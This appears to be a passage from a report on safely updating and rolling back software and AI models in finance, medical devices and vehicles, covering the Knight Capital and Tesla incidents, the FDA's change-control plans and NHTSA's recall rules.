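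The update changed the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had traded all the shares. Knight wrote the new code to take part in a scheme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that made the program run that function. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that showed when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending out smaller orders after the customer's order had been filled.

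Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The staging gave little protection because the scheme that would use the flag did not open until 1 August.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

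When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders triggered it there too.

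In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totalling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw the holdings grow soon after the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits, raise alarms or stop orders.

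Knight's software had no trained model, and few medical models could do so much damage in 45 minutes. The lesson about rollback still applies to AI models because the fault was a mismatch between the restored code and its inputs. Leaving Power Peg on the servers had done no harm before the scheme opened. By 1 August, customers were sending orders that used the flag's new meaning, but the old code still applied the previous one.

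Restoring an old version of an AI model can fail if its inputs have changed since it was replaced. Suppose a hospital changes a field in its records from "on a ventilator" to "receiving oxygen" to suit a new version. If it then restores the old version, the model will treat everyone receiving oxygen as being on a ventilator. A rehearsal that uses last year's inputs would miss this error, so the team also has to test the old version on current inputs.

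Knight would have done better to disconnect the program first and investigate afterwards. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a program. It also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

### Tesla's beta 10.3, October 2021

Tesla recovered much faster from a bad release of its Full Self-Driving beta, a test version of its driver-assistance software. The timeline below draws on Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), including the version it first filed in October, and a Reuters report published by Gadgets 360 (2021).

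| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October | Chief executive Elon Musk says that internal testers have found a regression in some left turns and that the release will probably slip by a day |
| Late on Saturday | Tesla releases the new version to owners in the beta |
| Sunday morning, 24 October | Owners begin to report false collision warnings and unexpected braking |
| Within hours | Tesla cancels installations still waiting, turns off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars, "and/or" returns cars to earlier software |
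| Sunday evening | Engineers reproduce the fault, find its cause and write a correction, which colleagues test overnight |
| Monday morning, 25 October | Tesla starts sending out the corrected version and turns the functions back on for cars that have it |
| Tuesday 26 October | Tesla decides to conduct a recall |
| Friday 29 October | All but 17 of 11,704 cars have the corrected version or a later one |
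| Friday 12 November | Every affected car has it, by a revised count of 11,728 |

The recall report identifies the faulty software as version 2021.36.5.2, which owners knew as 10.3. FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error* quotes NHTSA's statement that Tesla uninstalled 10.3 and then released 10.3.1.

The fault occurred when a parked car woke from a mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The chips could lose contact, and the neural networks that process video then ran less consistently. The networks sometimes produced a negative speed for a nearby vehicle, which could trigger a false warning or make the car brake. Tesla attributed the fault to communication between the chips and mentioned no change to the networks' weights.

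Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been about the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. It recovered quickly partly because the fault was easy to notice, engineers could reproduce it at will, and Tesla could reach every car wirelessly.

Tesla used all three responses within two days. Musk announced that the company was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily", but Tesla did not report how many cars returned to that version, and some owners said they had lost the beta entirely. Turning off automatic emergency braking stopped the false alarms but left distracted drivers without that safeguard. Tesla tested the correction for one night, which was long enough to show whether it removed the known fault but too short to rule out new, rarer ones.

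The version Tesla went back to almost certainly had a hazard of its own, a "rolling stop" function that let a car drive through some junctions where every driver must stop without first coming to a complete halt. According to Tesla's recall report, the beta had included this function since October 2020. Tesla decided to disable it after meeting NHTSA in January 2022, and told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* to expect the change from early February. Removing the function by rollback would have meant returning to software from before October 2020 and losing more than a year of other corrections, so disabling only that function made more sense.

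### Why devices refuse older software

Many vehicles and medical devices block the installation of earlier software versions, because an attacker could use one to reopen a security hole that a later version closed. A digital signature alone does not prevent this, because it only proves that the manufacturer issued the software, which is also true of the old version.

The usual defence is a number that can only increase. *RFC 9124*, a document by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz from the body that develops internet standards, requires one in the manifest, the signed description that accompanies each update. *Exceptional operations*, part of the guidance for Uptane, a widely known system for securing vehicle updates, describes two such checks. The car rejects an instruction file with a lower version number than the last one, and it rejects software with a lower release counter than the software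 it replaces. The second check still protects the car if an attacker takes over the server that sends the installation instructions.

These checks also block the manufacturer's own rollback, unless it issues the old software as a new release. If version 8 is faulty, the manufacturer can package the contents of version 7 as version 9 and sign it. The car accepts it because the version number is higher. An attacker cannot do the same without the signing key. *RFC 9124* allows for this, since its number is meant to prevent reversions "against the policies of the relevant authority", and an authorised rollback complies with those policies.

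A manufacturer can also choose to raise the release counter only when an update closes a security hole. Versions released between two such updates then share a counter value and can replace one another, because Uptane's check rejects only a lower value. Apertis, a project that develops software for devices, instead recommends letting a device return to the old version only until it has confirmed that the new one works. This gives attackers little time to exploit a rollback, but the device cannot go back if a fault appears a month later.

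A signature authorises a rollback but doesn't make the old software safe. If version 7 had a security hole, re-releasing it as version 9 will bring the hole back. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by putting the old weights into the current, repaired software, but nobody will have run that combination before, so they have to test it and should do so before the release. They should also know who holds the signing key at weekends.

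Some cars cannot restore their previous software on their own. Small computers called control units run individual parts of a car, and Uptane's *Best practices* points out that those with little storage cannot roll back. A failed installation can leave the camera on one version and the brakes on another. If every unit can store both versions, a central unit can wait until all of them are ready and then switch them together. Otherwise the car can keep retrying the update, or the owner may have to take it to a mechanic.

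### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring the old version affects only later cases. Patients whom the faulty version cleared have already gone home, and banks have already turned away applicants it rejected. The team has to find these people, and it can do so only if it recorded which version produced each output.

Suppose a faulty version read 4,000 scans before the hospital withdrew it. The hospital can run the old version on the same scans and have a radiologist review those where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 7%, as in the example of 1,000 cases at the start, the radiologist reviews 280 scans. This will find nearly every patient who was harmed because the update changed the answer, but not patients whom both versions misjudged. A bank can re-score refused applicants in the same way and invite some to apply again, but it cannot make up for a house that an applicant has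 since lost to another buyer.

Faulty outputs also remain in records, where other people and programs use them. A wrong risk score may influence a doctor who sees the patient next month, and a developer may train a new model on it. *Phorecaster365* recommends issuing a correction that identifies the affected versions and the follow-up needed, since a rollback does not erase forecasts that others have already used. A hospital should mark a wrong score as withdrawn instead of deleting it, because someone may need to explain a treatment that was based on it.

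Users also keep habits they formed under the bad release. Like the workers who had to relearn Marvin's errors, people adjust to an update, and a rollback makes them adjust a second time. Nurses who spent two weeks dismissing false alarms may go on dismissing real ones after the rollback, so the hospital should tell them when the old version returned and which alarms they can trust again.

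## Medical devices: what the FDA requires of an update

A manufacturer that has tested an update and prepared a rollback may still need the FDA's permission to release the update. Whether it does depends on how the device first reached the market, how much the update changes, and what the manufacturer agreed with the FDA beforehand.

### When a change needs a new submission

A company can bring a medical device to the US market by three main routes. If the device resembles one already on sale, the company files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the two are substantially equivalent. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

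The FDA requires a new submission for a 510(k) device if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or makes a major difference to its intended use. The test is stricter for a PMA device, which needs a supplement to its approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies. The manufacturer documents lesser changes in its quality system, the procedures the law requires it to keep for designing and producing devices.

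The manufacturer is the first to judge how significant a change is. Retraining a model to find more tumours would normally need a submission, while correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not. Changes to preprocessing are harder to judge because even a different file format can ruin a model's results, as it did in Toronto.

### Law and recommendation

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a PCCP together with a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new 510(k) or PMA supplement, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA has pointed out that the section covers all devices, not only software. The FDA had also accepted some plans before the law existed, according to *IMDRF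 details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

Section 515C says little about what a plan should contain. Most of the detail comes from the FDA's guidance, which does not bind manufacturers.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| A change consistent with an authorised PCCP needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement | Law |
| The changes must keep the device within its intended use | Law |
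| The manufacturer must make the changes under its quality system | Law |
| The FDA may demand performance requirements, labelling, and notices if the device does not work as intended | Law, at the FDA's discretion |
| The plan has three parts, and its protocol has four | Recommendation |
| The manufacturer tests each new version against the original and the last modified version | Recommendation |
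| The manufacturer does not release a change that fails its acceptance criteria | Recommendation |
| The manufacturer has criteria or a plan for rollback | A question in an appendix |

A recommendation becomes binding once a manufacturer writes it into a plan and the FDA authorises that plan. Departing from the plan would then generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms that allow the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer can still skip a planned change or send the FDA an ordinary submission instead.

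The FDA issued its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) reports only one change, the removal of references to the Biden administration's AI policies, such as the 2023 executive order from which the December text took its definitions of AI and machine learning. The substance appears unchanged, because *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August version as having the same three parts, four-part protocol and kinds of example.

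### What the plan contains

The three parts of a PCCP are:

1. The description of modifications, which lists the planned changes, the reasons for them and how often the manufacturer expects to make them. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.
2. The modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
3. The impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

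A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data, accept images from another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. It might also plan a version for patients who were underrepresented in the original data. The FDA judges each proposal by the risk of the device, so it may accept a change for one product and refuse the same change for another.

The four parts of the protocol follow an update from data to release.

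| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer describes | One of the FDA's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new cases, and keep test cases away from developers | Will the cases come from consecutive patients? |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining | How will developers limit overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data? |
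| Performance evaluation | The study design, measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests | How will the tests show that a gain in sensitivity has not cost too much specificity? |
| Update procedures | How the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it | Will users be able to decline the update? |

### From a passed test to a release

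Comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified one limits bio-creep. Section 515C has a similar safeguard for 510(k) devices. A company seeking clearance based on its product's similarity to a device with a PCCP must compare the product with the version of that device that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this rule, competitors could build on a series of updates that the FDA had never reviewed individually.

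A manufacturer may not release a change that failed its test, but it may run the test again if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A retest is reasonable when, for example, someone mislabelled a batch of test scans. But a team that looks for labelling mistakes only after a failure will pass more bad versions than its stated error rate suggests. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by listing the acceptable reasons for a retest in its plan.

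The plan should also state whether software will install each change automatically or a person will decide. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how much they can change. Updates can be global, with the same change for every device, or local, with different changes for different hospitals or even patients. A local update may suit one hospital's patients better, but it leaves fewer cases for testing each version, and a fault at one hospital is then weaker evidence of risk at another.

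Neither the main text of the December 2024 guidance nor its detailed questions about protocols mention shadow mode or canary releases. The closest questions are whether tests on a stored database are enough for the risks of the change, and when and how the manufacturer will install the update. A "global" change is the same on every device but need not reach them all on the same day, so a manufacturer can release it in stages.

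A manufacturer that writes those stages into its plan has to follow them. This would reassure hospitals, but it gives manufacturers a reason to leave the stages out. Most changes to an authorised PCCP need a new submission, so a company that promised to start with five hospitals could need the FDA's agreement to start with three. It could avoid this by specifying a range, or by setting a minimum number of cases for each stage instead of a number of sites.

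For monitoring, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will track adverse events separately for each update and notice a drop in performance among particular groups of patients. It also asks about misdiagnoses that do not meet the definition of an adverse event, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. Few monitoring plans for ordinary software include such a rerun, which could reveal a missed diagnosis for some patients.

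In the last of the December text's nine questions about monitoring, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan to return devices to a previous version, "if applicable". Brown and Szewczyk list rollback criteria among the contents of the update procedures in the August 2025 version without that qualification, but a short summary could easily have omitted it. The FDA recommends including this information in both versions but does not require it.

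The law seldom prevents a rollback. Under the FDA's separate guidance on software changes, restoring a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version usually needs no new 510(k). But a manufacturer that rolls back to reduce a risk to health generally has to report this to the FDA within 10 working days. The rules are less clear for a device that has had several updates under a PCCP, because the manufacturer may want to restore a version other than the one the FDA last cleared. The manufacturer can settle this beforehand by listing in its plan the versions it may restore.

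### An alarm that the manufacturer may change, and one it may not

The FDA illustrates the limits of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with an imaginary device for intensive care. An AI model reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

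In the first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases it without a new submission.

In the second, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as the previous version, but the manufacturer notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contains neither the new claim nor a method for testing it. A forecast needs different evidence from an alarm about the present. Someone has to decide how early a warning must come to be useful and how long to wait before counting it as false.

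Which scenario applies therefore depends on what the manufacturer planned and what it claims, and only partly on how much the model has changed. The plan can cover a complete replacement of the weights but not a new sentence in the instructions. Brown and Szewczyk describe a similar example for software that analyses skin lesions. The manufacturer may extend it to other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but needs a new submission to add thermal images or to offer the product directly to patients.

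### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. The disease is hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases, and a surgical biopsy to confirm the diagnosis can cause serious complications. The FDA authorised the first version through the De Novo route, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

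Version 1 used only chest computed tomography (CT) scans. Version 2 combines the old network with a new one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients whose results had supported the first version's authorisation. The patients came from two US centres, and 83 of them had the disease. Specialists from several fields had agreed on each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of patients.

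| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points for sensitivity and specificity, and version 2 met it easily on both. Across all 300 patients, the difference in sensitivity was +3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), and the difference in specificity was +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7).

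A 10-point margin is wide for a model with a sensitivity of 41%, because the update could have found almost a quarter fewer cases than version 1 and still passed. The plan also required version 2 to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, but these would have allowed a similar drop. Version 2 would have passed even with a margin of 2 points.

The published figures also show that the two versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients and differed on 10. Version 2 had six more correct answers, so it corrected eight errors and introduced two. Two negative flips in 300 is a low rate for an update that adds a new network, probably because version 2 still contains the old one. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between the versions, but this seems to come from comparing how many patients each version flagged, which was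 63 for both. Comparing the eight corrections with the two new errors would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is still too weak to show that version 2 is more accurate.

The choice of patients is the study's main weakness. IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on them when it built version 2. None of them were in the training data, and the researchers describe the dataset as locked, which rules out the most direct form of overfitting. The patients also came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. Results from a fixed set of old cases cannot reflect current patients and care, which is why the FDA asks manufacturers how they will add newer data.

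Old cases also cannot show how the new inputs behave in a working hospital. Lung capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, and the fallback handled them. But a live system might receive a value from last year, or a percentage where the model expects litres. A short silent trial would reveal such errors, but the study does not describe one.

Version 2 was also no better at detecting the disease in patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value. Both versions found only 11.8% of these cases. A doctor who hears that the product now uses lung capacity might expect it to have improved for these patients, so the release notes should correct that impression.

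### How many plans exist, and what the public can see

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 devices with such plans up to the end of 2024, 15 of which used AI. The FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices by then, so about 1.5% of them had a plan. Nobody appears to have published a later total, but the number has probably grown, because the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024.

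The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must reach and how users will be told about the changes. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) cites a study of machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 that found limited use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and considerable variation in transparency. A hospital therefore can't rely on the public summary to learn what may change in a product it buys. It can ask for the list of planned changes and the acceptance criteria before it signs a contract, when the manufacturer has most reason to answer.

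### International principles and the EU's rule

On 6 August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a final document known as N90. It covers all medical device software, with or without AI. Its three parts closely match the FDA's, although IMDRF calls the second one a "change plan". The document is not binding, and some countries do not accept such plans.

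The IMDRF is slightly more demanding than the FDA about acceptance criteria for testing, which it says should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. It also expects the plan to contain a mechanism that stops a failed change from being released. It says less than the FDA about what happens after release. N90 mentions monitoring and notes that manufacturers may have to remedy problems with updated software, but it doesn't mention shadow mode, canary releases or rollback.

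Preparing a plan takes time and can delay a product's launch, so N90 suggests that a manufacturer could submit it with the first change to the device instead of with the original application. By then the manufacturer will also know more about which changes the device needs.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar effect through different rules. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment checks that a product meets EU requirements, and for these devices it involves an independent organisation called a notified body. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

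Khan and Saeed point out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. EU medical device law, which applies alongside the Act, has no directly equivalent concept. Until standards settle the matter, they would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. Under this cautious reading, most worthwhile retraining that the provider had not planned in detail would need to be assessed again, because retraining is usually meant to alter performance.

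The EU AI Act's high-risk obligations will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 under an amending law, the AI Omnibus (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Until the obligations apply, medical device law governs updates to these devices, mainly through notified bodies and the manufacturer's own quality system.

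### Models that the FDA does not review

Much of the AI in American hospitals never undergoes FDA review. Some of it does administrative work, such as scheduling. Some is decision-support software that the law does not treat as a device, because it gives clinicians recommendations and lets them check the reasoning independently. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion.

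The FDA relaxed its policy on decision support software in January 2026. It had previously treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exclusion, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency dropped this limit from its discussion of the legal criteria. The FDA also said it would not enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation. National Law Review gives the example of a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The maker of such a program can update it without asking the FDA, and needs no PCCP, as long as the program stays within the policy.

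The rules are less clear for models that hospitals build for themselves. A model that predicts sepsis can meet the legal definition of a device no matter who wrote it. But the duty to file a 510(k) applies to those who must register with the FDA as manufacturers, and licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register. It is debatable whether a hospital system with thousands of doctors counts as a practitioner. Hospitals generally run and retrain such models without an FDA submission.

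The hospital then has to check its own updates. Larger hospitals often have a committee of clinicians, data scientists and lawyers that approves new models, and an ethics board may review a silent trial if it counts as research. These bodies know the local patients and records, which the FDA does not. But they answer to the organisation that wants the model, and they may review a model's first version carefully and never see the retrained one. A small hospital may have nobody who can test an update.

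A hospital can borrow the structure of a PCCP without involving the FDA. Before the first release, its committee can list the changes the data team may make by itself, the tests each must pass, and the changes that need the committee's approval. The committee should also name someone outside the data team to run the tests.

### Faster improvement against outside review

Carvalho and colleagues argue that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) let patients benefit sooner from better models. Authorisation can take more than a year for some AI devices, and by then the data behind an update may be out of date. Repeated submissions are also a large burden. By the end of 2024, companies had submitted 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval (PMA), or about 32 per device. Most of these supplements had nothing to do with AI, but they show how often approved devices change.

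Slow approval can delay updates and also make them riskier. If every submission is expensive, a manufacturer has reason to save up changes and release them together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a fault. A plan that permits small changes makes it cheaper to release them one at a time.

In a PCCP, the manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results, and the FDA reviews those criteria. This is stricter than the process for a change that the manufacturer judges too minor for a submission. In that case, the manufacturer chooses the test, sets the standard and keeps the result in its own files.

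The objection to a PCCP is that nobody outside the company has to look at the results before release. The manufacturer collects the cases, runs the tests, investigates any failures and decides whether the update has passed. When it later sends the FDA a submission for another change, it should summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Inspectors can examine the records, but this depends on the FDA having enough staff. The FDA Group cites a 2025 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the FDA's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff and that more than 400 workers who supported inspections had left the agency.

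Ordinary submissions also rest on the manufacturer's own tests, since the FDA rarely runs its own. But a PCCP removes a reviewer with no stake in the product, who might ask why the test patients date from 2018 or whether a labelling error really explains a failed test. Judging by its results, Fibresolve's update probably did no harm, but outsiders can see those results only because the researchers chose to publish them. The FDA could restore much of the missing scrutiny, with little delay to updates, by requiring manufacturers to publish each update's test results on the day of its release, including how many cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

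## Road vehicles: what NHTSA and other authorities require

Carmakers can update the driving software in cars sold in the United States without a regulator's permission. US road law has no equivalent of FDA clearance, so manufacturers do not need a plan like a PCCP. The law relies mainly on duties that apply after a fault is discovered. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and a later update can reopen that approval.

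### Manufacturers certify their own vehicles

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum requirements for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, but it buys some afterwards to test. It can also investigate faults and order recalls.

NHTSA's standards have little to do with how well a car drives. The agency designed them mainly around human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The brake standard, for example, limits a car's stopping distance. It doesn't address whether the car brakes at the right moment, as NHTSA acknowledged in a June 2026 proposal described in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). A car can therefore still comply with every standard after an update that makes it change lanes too aggressively.

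The law covers such an update through a broader duty to keep vehicles free of safety defects, meaning faults that create an unreasonable risk of accidents or injury, whether or not a standard mentions them. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect or breach a standard must report this to NHTSA and recall the vehicles. The main deadlines are as follows.

| What happens | What the company must do | Deadline |
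|---|---|---|
| It decides that vehicles have a safety defect or breach a standard | Report this to NHTSA | 5 working days |
| It files that report | Write to the owners | 60 days |
| It has told the owners | Report how many vehicles it has fixed | Every quarter for two years, then once a year for three |
| It learns of a serious crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use | Report the crash | 5 days |
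| It learns of a less serious crash with automated driving in use | Report the crash | Monthly |

The first deadline starts when the company makes its own decision, so a slow investigation postpones it. But a federal court held in 1983 that a manufacturer cannot escape the duty by declining to reach a conclusion, and NHTSA can fine companies that take too long. Ford had to pay $165 million after NHTSA found that it had been late to recall cars with faulty rear cameras, according to Quartz (2026).

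### Crash reports

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. Before that, it learned haphazardly of crashes involving automation, through news reports, the police or voluntary company reports. The order names the companies that must report. It covers automated driving systems (ADS), designed to do all the driving under stated conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road.

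A company must report a crash to NHTSA if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report serious crashes within five days of learning of them. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Other ADS crashes go into a monthly report.

The current version of the order, in effect since June 2025, no longer requires several companies to report the same crash, or any company to file a report for a month without crashes. It also excludes some kinds of crash that NHTSA had seldom followed up. Under this version, companies reported 517 crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). NHTSA says that following up reports had prompted seven recalls and contributed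 to seven formal investigations by July 2026. It is writing a proposal to make the order a permanent regulation.

These counts do not show which kind of system is safer, because companies need not report minor crashes for Level 2 systems and the order does not collect miles driven. People outside NHTSA often cannot compare crashes before and after an update, because companies have had the software version withheld from the published reports as confidential. The order also covers only crashes, so companies need not report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, as Waymo cars did in 2025.

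### Why a corrected fault can still need a recall

A recall legally requires a manufacturer to report the fault, tell owners and provide a free remedy, which can be an over-the-air update rather than a garage visit. A company that has already sent the update must still report the fault and tell owners. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency vehicles, and told the company that an over-the-air update that mitigates a safety defect requires a recall. Tesla filed one for beta 10.3 later that month, although nearly every affected car had the correction within days.

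Recall paperwork is useful because an update rarely reaches every car at once. Tesla recalled 27,185 vehicles in late 2024 over another rear-camera fault. Its figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V718* (2026) show that 443 of them still lacked the remedy in the April 2025 report, and 8 a year later. Without the recall, nobody outside Tesla, except perhaps the owners, would have known about those cars. An owner who reversed into something before the update arrived would have had no reason to suspect the software.

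A report lets NHTSA ask whether the correction works, as it is now doing with Waymo's school-bus fix, and leaves a public record of the faults a company's releases have introduced. This applies even when a company owns all the vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. By 19 December, every Zoox vehicle in use on public roads already had new software.

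The best argument against such recalls is that they might make the public less attentive to recall notices. A driver who gets several letters about faults that have already been fixed may ignore one about a fault that requires her to stop driving. This risk is a good reason to change the letters, but not to stop reporting the faults. U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that has not become law, has a section on modern recall notices.

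### Tesla's version 2026.8.6

In April 2026, a Tesla software release delayed the rear camera image, so a driver who shifted into reverse could see a blank screen for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up. The federal rear-visibility standard allows two seconds. The fault affected 218,868 cars built between 2017 and January 2024 with Tesla's older "Hardware 3" computer. Most of the dates below come from Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026).

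| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 10 April | Tesla's engineers learn that one of the company's own test cars shows the picture late, and Tesla stops sending the version to customers |
| Saturday 11 April | Tesla starts sending a corrected version, 2026.8.6.1 |
| 13 to 24 April | Engineers work out which customers' cars the fault could affect |
| Monday 27 April | Tesla decides that the cars breached the standard |
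| Monday 4 May | Tesla reports to NHTSA, by which time more than 99.92% of the cars have the correction |
| Wednesday 6 May | NHTSA makes the recall public |
| Friday 3 July | Planned date for letters to owners |

Tesla used both of its legal deadlines in full, filing on the fifth working day after its decision and planning the letters to owners for the sixtieth day after the filing. An owner who relied on the letter would have heard about the fault 12 weeks after Tesla found it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* (2026), a web page for owners, explains that cars with the corrected version need no further action. At the 99.92% rate, at most about 175 cars still needed that version on the day of the filing.

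Tesla's filing describes a problem with displaying camera pictures and doesn't mention a neural network. The case is still relevant to model updates because they reach the car in the same packages. A team that looks only at fleet-wide averages can also easily miss a fault confined to older hardware. Tesla could have caught this one by measuring how long the picture took to appear on each type of computer in the first cars to receive the release.

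Customer complaints gave little warning of the fault. By 1 May, Tesla had found 27 warranty claims and 2 field reports that might relate to it, or about one for every 7,500 cars, even though it estimated that every car had the fault. Many drivers may have had the faulty version for only a few days or not reversed so soon after starting. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The cars complied with the standard when Tesla built them, but a later update made them noncompliant. Certification at the factory is therefore weak evidence that a car's software complies several years later. The duty to recall addressed this problem here, but it depended on Tesla noticing the fault.

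### Avride's lane changes

Avride develops automated driving system (ADS) software and runs it on converted cars in Texas, some of which carry passengers who book through Uber. A human operator sits in the driver's seat. In certain situations, the software could make the car veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or leaving it enough room. The software gave little warning, so the operator sometimes had too little time to take over.

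NHTSA found the pattern through crashes that Avride reported under the Standing General Order. It opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 after watching videos of reported crashes in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury, in a fleet of about 200 vehicles. Avride's filing, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), refers to 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026.

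On 26 June, NHTSA asked Avride for more information. Avride then reviewed the incidents together, along with its records of near misses and operator takeovers. It answered NHTSA on 7 August, and on 13 August its safety board decided the behaviour warranted a recall. Avride filed its report covering 223 automated driving systems on 19 August, within the five working days allowed.

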